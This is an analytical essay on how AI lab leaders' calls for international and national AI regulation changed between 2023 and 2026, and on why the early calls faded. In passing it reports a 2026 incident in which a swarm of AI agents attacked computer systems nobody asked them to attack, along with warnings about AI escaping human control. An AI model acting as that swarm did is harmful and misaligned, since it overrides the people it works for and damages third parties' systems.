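Altman kept asking for an international agency for almost a year after OpenAI's May 2023 post. The clearest change came in July 2024, when he described an inspectorate as one option for an American-led coalition. In May 2025 he told senators that compulsory vetting of new models would be "disastrous". In 2026 OpenAI, Hassabis and Amodei all called again for international coordination and binding rules, but their requests had changed, and Altman and his two rivals had almost reversed their positions on licensing.

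### The last calls for an IAEA

On 13 February 2024, Altman spoke by video to the World Governments Summit in Dubai and repeated his call for a body like the IAEA, according to Newsday (2024). He thought debate was still healthy, but that "at some point in the next few years" the world would have to move to an action plan with real support everywhere. He also said that the AI industry should not lead when governments wrote the rules. According to *WGS 2024* (Gokulan, 2024), he also wanted audits and safety measures in place before anyone deployed AGI or superintelligence, and suggested that the United Arab Emirates host a one-day conference of world leaders on the subject.

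OpenAI's 2023 post had given no date and asked for no meeting, so Altman had become slightly more specific on both points, although a one-day conference is a small step towards an inspectorate.

He returned to the idea at Harvard on 1 May. HKS Student Review's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* quotes him as finding "something like an IAEA for advanced AI systems" quite compelling. He imagined about ten systems worldwide above the threshold, each subject to the equivalent of "weapons and specters" (presumably weapons inspectors). International policy would focus on catastrophic risks that affect everyone.

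At Harvard, Altman was more open than OpenAI had been in 2023 about what could make the plan fail. He thought it would work if the technology developed as he expected. But if somebody could build AGI on a laptop, which he thought unlikely but possible, governments would need "a super different policy approach". He also said that AI policy works best "downstream" of the science, adapting to discoveries instead of anticipating them. That is hard to reconcile with an agency that has to be ready before dangerous systems arrive.

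Altman made his last clear appeal of this period on the All-In podcast on 10 May. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says an international agency should monitor the 'most powerful'* (2024) reports that he expected frontier systems to become capable of "significant global harm" and did not think this was "decades and decades" away. He wanted an international agency to monitor the most powerful systems and ensure "reasonable safety testing", much as regulators do for aeroplanes.

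Altman preferred an agency to detailed legislation because he thought that whatever lawmakers wrote would be wrong within 12 months. This is a good reason to let experts set the tests and thresholds, although an agency still needs a law or treaty to give it any power. He also said he was "super nervous about regulatory overreach", but accepted that governments could also do too little.

Altman had expressed similar worries about small companies in 2023, so his position on the podcast had not changed much. His appeals therefore continued well into the spring of 2024, after the European Parliament had approved the AI Act and while California was debating SB 1047.

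### "There is no third option"

On 25 July 2024 the *Washington Post* published Altman's article "Who will control the future of AI?". He described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI widely, and in the other, authoritarian governments use it to strengthen and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote, as quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024). He cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world.

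Axios (2024) quotes the article at length. Altman wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition", and he thought the United States had to get four things right:

- security that stops hackers from stealing model weights and training data,
- many more data centres and power plants,
- clear rules on AI exports and foreign investment, and
- global governance.

The IAEA appears only under the last of these. Altman wrote that he had "spoken in the past" about something like it, and offered the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) as another possible model. ICANN, which the US government established in 1998, coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. It has no inspectors, so a body modelled on it could set common technical standards for AI without examining laboratories. Ma's summary of the article mentions ICANN but not the IAEA.

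Altman had already told Senator Graham in 2023 that controls on AI did not need a world organisation behind them, and that American power over chips could draw other countries in. But thirteen months before the article appeared, he had asked an audience in Beijing to help make AI safe. In the article, he described China mainly as a government that the coalition had to beat. Such a coalition could still inspect its own members, but it would have much more trouble persuading China to admit inspectors, because its stated purpose was to keep China behind.

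Altman still supported safety testing. In a television special with Oprah Winfrey that September, he said the government should work out how to test AI systems for safety "like we do for aircraft or new medicines", according to Quartz, and added that this was "now happening". A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had signed a testing agreement with the American safety institute. It had also opposed SB 1047. The testing agreement was weaker than Altman's comparison suggested, because it was voluntary, whereas aircraft makers and drug companies can't sell a product that fails its official tests.

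### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay mostly about the good that AI could do. In its passages on international politics, he argued that democracies should decide the conditions under which powerful AI arrives. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* summarises his plan for doing this. An informal coalition of democracies would work closely with private AI companies to gain a clear lead. It would control the supply chain, build up its own capacity quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from authoritarian governments. It would then offer those governments a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing.

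Amodei's position had changed less than Altman's, since his 2023 Senate testimony had already stressed the supply chain and competition with China. The coalition contrasts more with the international panel he had backed in October 2023. That panel was meant to give all governments the same facts, while the coalition would give some of them an advantage over the others.

Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pause letter, criticised this strategy, which Amodei called the "entente". He argued that it was fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

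The most important question is probably whether the winner of the race can control the AI it builds. If it can, a lead lets democracies set terms that a rival has reason to accept. If it can't, a faster race brings the danger closer for the winner too, and it would have been better to use the time to negotiate an agreement to slow down. Amodei has himself warned about loss of control, so he can't easily dismiss the second possibility. In 2023 he argued that a large enough lead would give the United States time to be careful, but this works only if whoever is ahead uses the time that way.

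(Amodei's national proposals were also modest in these years. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose their safety procedures, the tests they run and any serious incidents.)

### What Hassabis asked for in 2025

Hassabis was still arguing for international rules in February 2025, when he attended the AI Action Summit in Paris. He told Axios (2025) that "it has to be international" because otherwise nations would compete. He said governments, companies, academics and civil society would need to take part.

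Hassabis was not optimistic, and compared the lack of cooperation to the world's record on climate change. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, which critics already thought too weak. Axios noted that he had no specific plan for creating the cooperation he wanted. In October 2023, by contrast, he had named three organisations and the order in which he would build them.

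In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, April 2025), Hassabis was asked what kept him up at night. He named international standards and cooperation, "not just between countries, but also between companies and researchers", as the field approached AGI. He thought AGI might be five to ten years away and that society was not ready. He wanted common standards for how developers build such systems, what goals they give them and how people use them, because a system built in one place can affect people everywhere.

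In the same interview, Hassabis defended Google's decision to drop an old promise that DeepMind's technology would not serve military purposes. He said the world had become much more dangerous and that people could no longer assume "democratic values are going to win out". So he shared some of Altman's and Amodei's concern about rival powers. Unlike them, he still presented international cooperation as the goal, although he had become vaguer about how to reach it.

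### Altman's return to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to Congress for the first time since the 2023 licensing hearing, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) describes the senators as largely friendly and deferential. Ted Cruz, the chairman, opened by attacking European regulation and President Biden's executive order. Altman put aside his prepared remarks to tell a story about learning to program as a boy in St Louis. He called America "an incredible and special thing" and added, "I don't want to live in Europe either."

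According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, Altman said that proposals to make developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. Asked about a much milder measure, having NIST set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later said he favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* describes the rejected proposal slightly differently, as a requirement for government approval before release. This differs from vetting, which a company can do thoroughly on its own before releasing a model without asking anyone. Altman wanted both vetting and government approval in 2023, when he proposed tests that a model must pass and an agency that could refuse a licence. GigaLaw says that creating the agency had been his "number one" recommendation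 and calls the new position a "striking reversal".

In 2023, Altman wanted licences only for future systems. That position makes his 2025 testimony harder to defend. The best models of May 2025 were far more capable than GPT-4, so by his own earlier reasoning the time for licences had come closer.

Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had published a detailed licensing plan in May 2023, testified beside him. Lima-Strong counts both among the executives who urged a hands-off approach. Smith told the senators that the most important factor in the contest with China was "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world".

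### The appeals return, January to July 2026

At Davos in January 2026, the journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause in developing larger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if every other big AI company were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, adding that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration among developers as AGI came close. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) takes the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter and connects it with the idea of a CERN for AI.

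This was more than Hassabis had offered in 2023, when he did not sign the pause letter. But he was answering a hypothetical question, and his answer depended on a condition he could not meet by himself.

Amodei published a 38-page warning on 26 January 2026. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he thought governments, companies and the public were greatly underestimating the dangers. He also spoke of "immense and grave risks" in a World Economic Forum podcast that also featured Hassabis.

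In Delhi the following month, Altman said the world urgently needed to regulate AI and again recommended a body like the IAEA, about 19 months after he had mentioned one in the *Washington Post*.

OpenAI set out its new position on 8 June in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected national and global coordination to become more important. They wanted an international organisation that "helps coordinate leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk". They wrote that one of its aims should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society could keep up.

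Altman and Pachocki devoted most of the same document to faster progress. The first of OpenAI's three main goals was to build an automated AI researcher, and they expected that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. They argued that alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, is so difficult that researchers will need such systems to help. On this view, the company has to speed up AI research to make AI safe, while an international organisation stands ready to slow everyone down. The two aims can coexist, but only if that organisation is able to slow development by the time OpenAI has built its automated researcher.

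Amodei asked for binding national rules in the same month. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had alarmed cybersecurity experts, proved that the risks had arrived. He wanted a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

1. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
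2. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.
3. The law would confine this power to the four risks and include protections against political favouritism.
4. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

The testers could be a government agency or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei thought aircraft, cars and medicines were the right comparison for now. He thought the most powerful systems might later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need harsher measures, but he did not want to legislate for that stage yet. OpenAI's founders had made a similar distinction in 2023 between existing systems and superintelligence, but Amodei now wanted enforceable rules for the earlier stage.

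On 1 July Altman proposed the US-led forum in the *Financial Times*, citing aviation and banking standards as models alongside the IAEA. Two weeks later Hassabis published a much more detailed plan, which he had already discussed with the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by a government agency.

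As Axios describes the plan, industry would fund the body, and most of its board would be independent. At first, labs would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests were shown to work, every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis wanted it to open within months.

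Hassabis's plan would apply to foreign and open models too, so it would have some international effect without a treaty. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to submit its models to the tests. But if it published a model's weights, Americans could download them whether or not the model had passed, and the board would never review a model that a foreign government kept for itself. Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control might have dangerous biological abilities.

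### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then develop faster than anyone could understand or control. It called for society to have "the option to buy time", but said competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which has since become the usual word for deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI progress without halting it.

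One copy of the statement lists 1,171 signatories, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) counted more than 1,200 at the start of August. Amodei is the only chief executive of a leading lab among the first 20 names. The others include Pachocki, Jack Clark, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, calling it "striking" that so many employees of rival companies had agreed.

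The 2023 extinction statement warned of a danger without proposing a remedy. *Pacing the Frontier* proposes one and names a government that should act on it. It asks only for the tools to slow down and leaves open whether anybody should use them, so a researcher who thought a slowdown unnecessary in 2026 could still sign it in case one became necessary later.

Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

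The leaders had not reached a general agreement. On the day the employees published their statement, Mark Zuckerberg argued that widely available "personal superintelligence" would protect against a few companies and governments controlling AI. Meta had made a similar argument in 2023. The day before, Amodei had called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and distillation that were helping China. Altman, according to Axios, was "trying to occupy both sides of the divide".

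### Three weeks in September

In June, Altman still opposed mandatory approval of models. On 9 September, OpenAI asked for binding national rules, a change that Euronews called a U-turn in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wanted Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" safety regulation before it adjourned. The regulation would apply only to the few labs that build the most capable systems, and would cover common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting.

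OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day. One would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. The other two covered chatbots for young people and companies that make synthetic genes. Lehane said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He now hoped that states would adopt similar rules, which Congress could later turn into national law. In 2024 OpenAI had told California that separate state laws on frontier AI would create a harmful patchwork.

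Lehane promised that OpenAI would argue for "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risks and keeping humans in control. He wrote that governments should also agree on when and how development "should slow or stop", even if that held back OpenAI's own models.

Three days later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of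 dollars of damage.

His plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order.

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He expected some forms of coordination to be legally difficult without government support.
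- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this was possible and they could verify compliance.

The order makes sense because a limit on progress does little good unless somebody can check compliance. The middle step also resembles the yearly growth limit that OpenAI's founders suggested in May 2023 without a way to check compliance.

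Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, quotes Amodei's appeal that "we owe it to humanity to try". Other leaders responded within two days. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies had joined the call, and ABC News (2026), in *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday*, reports that both Altman and Amodei had called for a slower pace. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, thought it rare for the major labs to agree on something so critical, but saw other forces still pushing for acceleration.

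On 23 September the executives presented their case to the United Nations Security Council. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed four opening speakers: Yoshua Bengio, as vice-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, followed by Altman, and then Amodei and Clément Delangue by video. Delangue cofounded Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Nobody from Google DeepMind or Meta was on the list.

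Swartz's *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei told the ministers that the risks now required governments to step in worldwide and that companies could not be left to regulate themselves. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) says the executives "pleaded" with the UN to set controls. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports warnings that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control. In July 2023, Jack Clark had also told the Security Council that governments could not leave AI to the private sector, but he asked them only to build up their ability to test it.

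President Trump, by contrast, said that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The United States can veto any binding measure in the Security Council, so the executives were asking for something that their own government could block and had just rejected.

### How the appeals of 2026 differ from those of 2023

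In 2023 OpenAI proposed an international body with strong powers, but in 2026 the strongest powers that lab leaders proposed were national. The organisation Altman and Pachocki proposed would coordinate, and their plan does not mention inspectors or audits. Countries could adopt Lehane's "compatible" approaches separately, without an organisation. However, the 2026 plans go further on stopping or slowing development, a power missing from OpenAI's 2023 list.

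By 2026, the proposals called for American leadership or support. OpenAI's founders did not say in 2023 which country should lead, although Altman told the Senate that the United States could. In 2026, Altman proposed a US-led forum, Hassabis proposed a US-led regulator, and the employees proposed an international effort with American support. This is realistic in that most of the leading companies are American, but it also made the proposals depend heavily on a president who rejected global regulation.

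China has regained only part of the role it once had in the leaders' proposals. In 2023 Altman asked Chinese scientists to help write common rules, but in 2024 he and Amodei wanted to stay ahead of China. Amodei's September plan includes authoritarian governments only in its final step and says that coordination among democracies should preserve the American lead. The Chinese government might reasonably ask why it should slow down to protect another country's lead. Amodei could answer that an AI system that nobody controls would harm both countries, but that is also a reason to talk to China earlier.

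On **slowing down**, Amodei wrote that pausing in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. That year's models couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any serious degree, so studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were much more informative, and that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger.

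This argument is strong for laboratory research but weaker for government, which was also a large part of the pause letter's case. Legislators could have used six months in 2023 to set up regulators, audits and a system for tracking chips, none of which depends on having a deceptive model to study. Amodei accepts a version of this in the same essay, where he writes that pacing would give society more time for "necessary public deliberations". He had told the Senate in 2023 that strict standards might have to slow AI substantially. So he was already prepared to accept a slowdown as a side effect of safety rules, but he did not yet ask for one directly.

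Amodei's account of Anthropic's views on regulation is also incomplete. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the company had concluded that transparency was the right approach for 2023 and 2024, because detailed rules might have missed the real risks. This matches the letter Anthropic sent to California in July 2024, but not his Senate testimony of July 2023, in which he asked for mandatory tests before release.

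The leaders have nearly traded positions on **licensing**. In 2023, Altman wanted a revocable licence, while Hassabis had proposed no national rules. By July 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both wanted a regulator that could keep a dangerous model off the American market, as a licensing authority could. OpenAI wanted compulsory tests and independent assessments, but Lehane did not ask for a regulator to have the power to refuse a release.

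OpenAI may reconcile Altman's June opposition to approvals with its September request for binding rules on the grounds that a law can require tests and still leave the release decision to the company. But Lehane also wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should stop, which makes that distinction less clear. Someone would have to stop a company that failed to meet one, and a regulator with that power would in effect be approving models.

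The leaders also wanted action much sooner than they had in 2023. Hassabis, who had spoken then of audits "one day", wanted the regulator he proposed to be working by the end of 2026.

### Had OpenAI "long believed" in an international organisation?

Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that they "have long believed there should ultimately be an international organization" to coordinate leading AI efforts. The dates partly support "long believed". OpenAI had published the idea just over three years earlier, and Altman repeated it in Dubai, at Harvard and on the All-In podcast in the first half of 2024. Even the July 2024 article included it as one possibility.

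The evidence is much thinner for the 19 months before February 2026. The most prominent statement is Altman's Senate testimony of May 2025, in which he doubted that the United States needed even NIST to set standards. It would be odd to think that while also believing that the world needed an inspectorate soon. But the word "ultimately" makes the claim hard to disprove, because a person can sincerely expect that an institution will be needed eventually and not mention it for years.

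The organisation OpenAI proposes has also changed, from an inspectorate to a body that "helps coordinate" the labs. OpenAI can fairly say that it has long believed in some international organisation, but it has not consistently argued for the one it first proposed.

### The record by leader and year

| Leader | Year | International proposals | National proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2023 | Authority like the IAEA, with inspections and audits | Revocable licences for the most capable models |
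| Altman | 2024 | Agency like the IAEA until May; from July, a US-led coalition with the IAEA or ICANN as possible models | Government safety tests |
| Altman | 2025 | American leadership over China | No compulsory vetting before release; "sensible regulation" |
| Altman and OpenAI | 2026 | Organisation that could coordinate a slowdown; US-led forum; compatible standards | Altman against mandatory approvals in June; OpenAI for compulsory tests and assessments in September |
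| Hassabis | 2023 | Expert panel, then a CERN for AI safety, then perhaps an IAEA | None |
| Hassabis | 2025 | International standards and cooperation, without a specific plan | None |
| Hassabis | 2026 | Pause if every company joined; slowdown coordinated by a US-led body | Tests that frontier models must pass, after a voluntary period |
| Amodei | 2023 | Expert panel without regulatory powers | Compulsory tests before release |
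| Amodei | 2024–25 | Coalition of democracies that controls the chip supply | Disclosure of safety procedures and incidents |
| Amodei | 2026 | Limits on the pace of progress among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments where possible | Compulsory third-party tests; government power to block or reverse a release |

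## Why did the calls fade within about a year?

On 10 May 2024 Altman still wanted an international agency to monitor the most powerful AI systems. Eleven weeks later, in the *Washington Post*, he mentioned the IAEA only as one possible model for a US-led coalition. Observers and the lab leaders have since suggested at least seven causes for the change. Most are real events or pressures, but it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

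The cause of the retreat must come before Altman's article of 25 July 2024, so the presidential election that November can explain only why positions hardened afterwards. A good explanation should also account for why the retreat didn't come sooner, since Altman kept repeating the appeal for almost a year after OpenAI first made it.

### Sixteen months without a catastrophe

By July 2024, GPT-4 had been available for 16 months, competitors had released models about as capable, and none of them had caused a disaster. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had strongly suspected AI would reshape policy as nuclear weapons once had. But to people who looked only at what AI could do then, it resembled the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency. Voters also put little pressure on politicians. Fortune (2026) describes AI at the time of Hinton's resignation as "mostly a story of astonishment", with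 no public backlash to support his warning.

This explains the politicians' behaviour better than the lab leaders'. OpenAI's founders had said in 2023 that existing models were about as risky as other internet technologies, so 16 quiet months were roughly what they had predicted. In May 2024 Altman still thought that systems capable of significant global harm were not decades away. But each harmless release makes a warning about future systems less believable to outsiders, even if the warning is true, so the leaders could have kept the same opinion and found fewer people willing to act on it.

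Techdirt's *2024* (2024) argues that "AI panic" peaked and then collapsed because the alarmists had gone too far, and it cites the European AI Act and California's SB 1047 as cautionary tales. Amodei partly agrees in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable, and the subject became polarised.

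There was certainly a backlash, but Techdirt's two examples don't show that it had defeated regulation by July 2024. The AI Act became law that year, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August.

### Governments had already done something

The first wave of appeals prompted much official activity. Besides the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes, the G7 countries ran the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. According to Lawfare, it produced a set of principles and a detailed code of conduct for AI developers, which covers the danger of models that copy themselves. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said after Bletchley that governments should not rely on companies to "mark their homework", the Press Herald reported. A minister who had just set up an institute to check the companies' work could reasonably think the most urgent request had been met.

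However, after these new arrangements had been made, Altman repeated his call for an agency at events in Dubai and at Harvard and on the All-In podcast, so they had not satisfied him. The arrangements probably made officials less interested in building another institution, but they do less to explain why anyone started describing China as the opponent.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Besides Altman and Brockman, the board had four members: Sutskever, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. All four voted against Altman. Their public statement, which Fan and Nguyen quote, said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

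The directors gave fuller accounts under oath in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. (The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).) Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document of evidence for what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Toner said there was "no one single cause", but a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

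The board lost within days. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, according to OODA Loop. Microsoft had put $13 billion into the company, and Nadella openly backed Altman, according to Fortune (2024). The remaining directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the merger didn't happen. Sutskever changed sides, later saying he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. IMD, a Swiss business school, noted that all three were known to worry about AI's possible harms.

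According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the reason. A committee of the new board had hired the firm to investigate, and it reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Toner's testimony is broadly consistent with its findings. But safety was at least in the background. OODA Loop repeats a Bloomberg report that Altman had tried to remove Toner after she co-wrote a paper containing some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive" to creating safe AGI.

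The failed dismissal of Altman changed who supervised him. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who also testified, worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Staff and investors had also shown that they could overrule the nonprofit board, which Altman had presented to the Senate as a safeguard.

The crisis leaves much of the retreat unexplained, though. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who wrote the IAEA proposal, all still worked at OpenAI afterward, and Altman kept recommending the agency for another six months.

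### The departures of May 2024

Sutskever left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, days after Altman's podcast interview. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned almost at once. The team's job was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power.

According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five people familiar with his team's work confirmed to Fortune that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. One source said the team had done some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately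 after the two men left. Lawfare concluded that the company had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously.

The timing of these departures fits better than that of any other proposed cause. Sutskever, who wrote the IAEA proposal with two colleagues, left between Altman's last clear appeal for the agency and the article that gave it lower priority. But timing alone is weak evidence, and Leike's statement suggests that the company's priorities had changed well before he resigned. The departures may therefore have been another result of whatever changed Altman's public position. The idea also did not depend on Sutskever, since Pachocki, who replaced him as chief scientist, co-wrote OpenAI's renewed call for an international organisation two years later.

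Events inside OpenAI also explain little about Hassabis, who still wanted international rules in 2025 but no longer named the institutions, or about Amodei, who had left OpenAI years earlier.

### The investors' campaign

While lab leaders were asking for regulation, others in Silicon Valley were organising against it. The most prominent was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI start-ups. In June 2023, its cofounder Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word manifesto that compared AI regulation to Prohibition (Fortune, 2023). In his account, "Baptists" sincerely believed alcohol was ruining America, while "bootleggers" supported the ban because they would get rich selling illegal liquor. He cast executives who wanted rules to protect them from competitors as the bootleggers.

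President Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned this argument into a campaign. Andreessen Horowitz sent the president a letter of protest, whose signatories included Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told the Press Herald that the big labs "do not speak for the vast majority" of people who had built the industry. He thought that reporting to the government would make developing new technology slower and more expensive. This complaint was weak against the order's main reporting duty, which began at 10²⁶ operations, more than any publicly known model had used by then. The letter also claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, which is that people can't see how AI models reach their conclusions, but Casado later admitted that this claim was false.

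People other than investors also defended open models. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called openness "an antidote, not a poison". LeCun, Ng and Mensch signed it, but so did the security expert Bruce Schneier and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, neither of whom was protecting a start-up investment. Ng told the Press Herald that he regretted not arguing harder against fears of extinction, which he thought gave governments cover to pass regulations.

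The investors then backed their arguments with money. In December 2023 Horowitz (2023), in *Politics and the Future*, announced that the firm would support political candidates for the first time. He cited nuclear power as an industry that "misguided and politicized regulation" can kill, seven months after OpenAI had offered nuclear regulation as a model for AI. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates* (2023) quotes him accusing large technology companies of wanting regulatory capture. The following February he also described parts of Biden's order as regulatory capture, according to Axios (2024). On 5 July Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to start-ups. Eleven days later Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Trump Vs. Biden*, discussed the presidential candidates' technology policies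 and announced that they would support Trump.

All this happened before Altman's article. People in his own industry were calling his proposals a trick, which gave politicians a respectable reason to distrust him. But Altman had kept up his calls for 11 months after Andreessen's manifesto. In its answer to the Press Herald, OpenAI pointed to a tweet in which he supported regulating established companies with powerful models but warned governments not to damage competition. He already held that position in May 2023. If the campaign affected the leaders, it probably did so indirectly, through the politicians they needed to persuade.

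### More money and more competitors

Training frontier models became extremely expensive, and a company that has to raise billions may not want to advertise new restrictions on its product. According to The American Bazaar (2026), OpenAI's lawyers at the Musk trial played depositions from McCauley and Mira Murati to show that the company's leaders thought massive outside investment was necessary. The lawyers were defending the company's turn towards profit, so they had a reason to stress this. Campbell testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products and less on research. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that even simple restraints were hard to pass because AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", a problem he called "the trap".

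Both pressures already existed when the appeals began, which counts against this explanation. Microsoft's $10 billion investment and Google's "code red" came before the IAEA proposal. Steadily growing pressure can still have a sudden effect once it becomes strong enough, but nobody has shown that it reached that point in the summer of 2024.

Competition can also give a company that would like to slow down more reason to want a rule that binds its rivals too, because slowing down alone would put it at a serious disadvantage. Semafor reports that Amodei and Hassabis both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down unilaterally.

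### Export controls and China

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls made a shared agency harder to build, because Washington was withholding the chips that the agency might have offered China in return for accepting inspections. A Chinese company that had obtained chips despite the controls would also have exposed itself and its supplier by declaring the chips to inspectors.

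The controls also offered American leaders an alternative to negotiation. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that if democratic countries stopped developing AI, authoritarian ones "would simply keep going", and he says he cannot see how to convince them to stop. As in 2023, he wants chip controls to give democracies time to be careful. He estimates this would work for only a few years, after which China would make its own chips. A government that believes this has little incentive to design an agency with China, at least until the delay ends.

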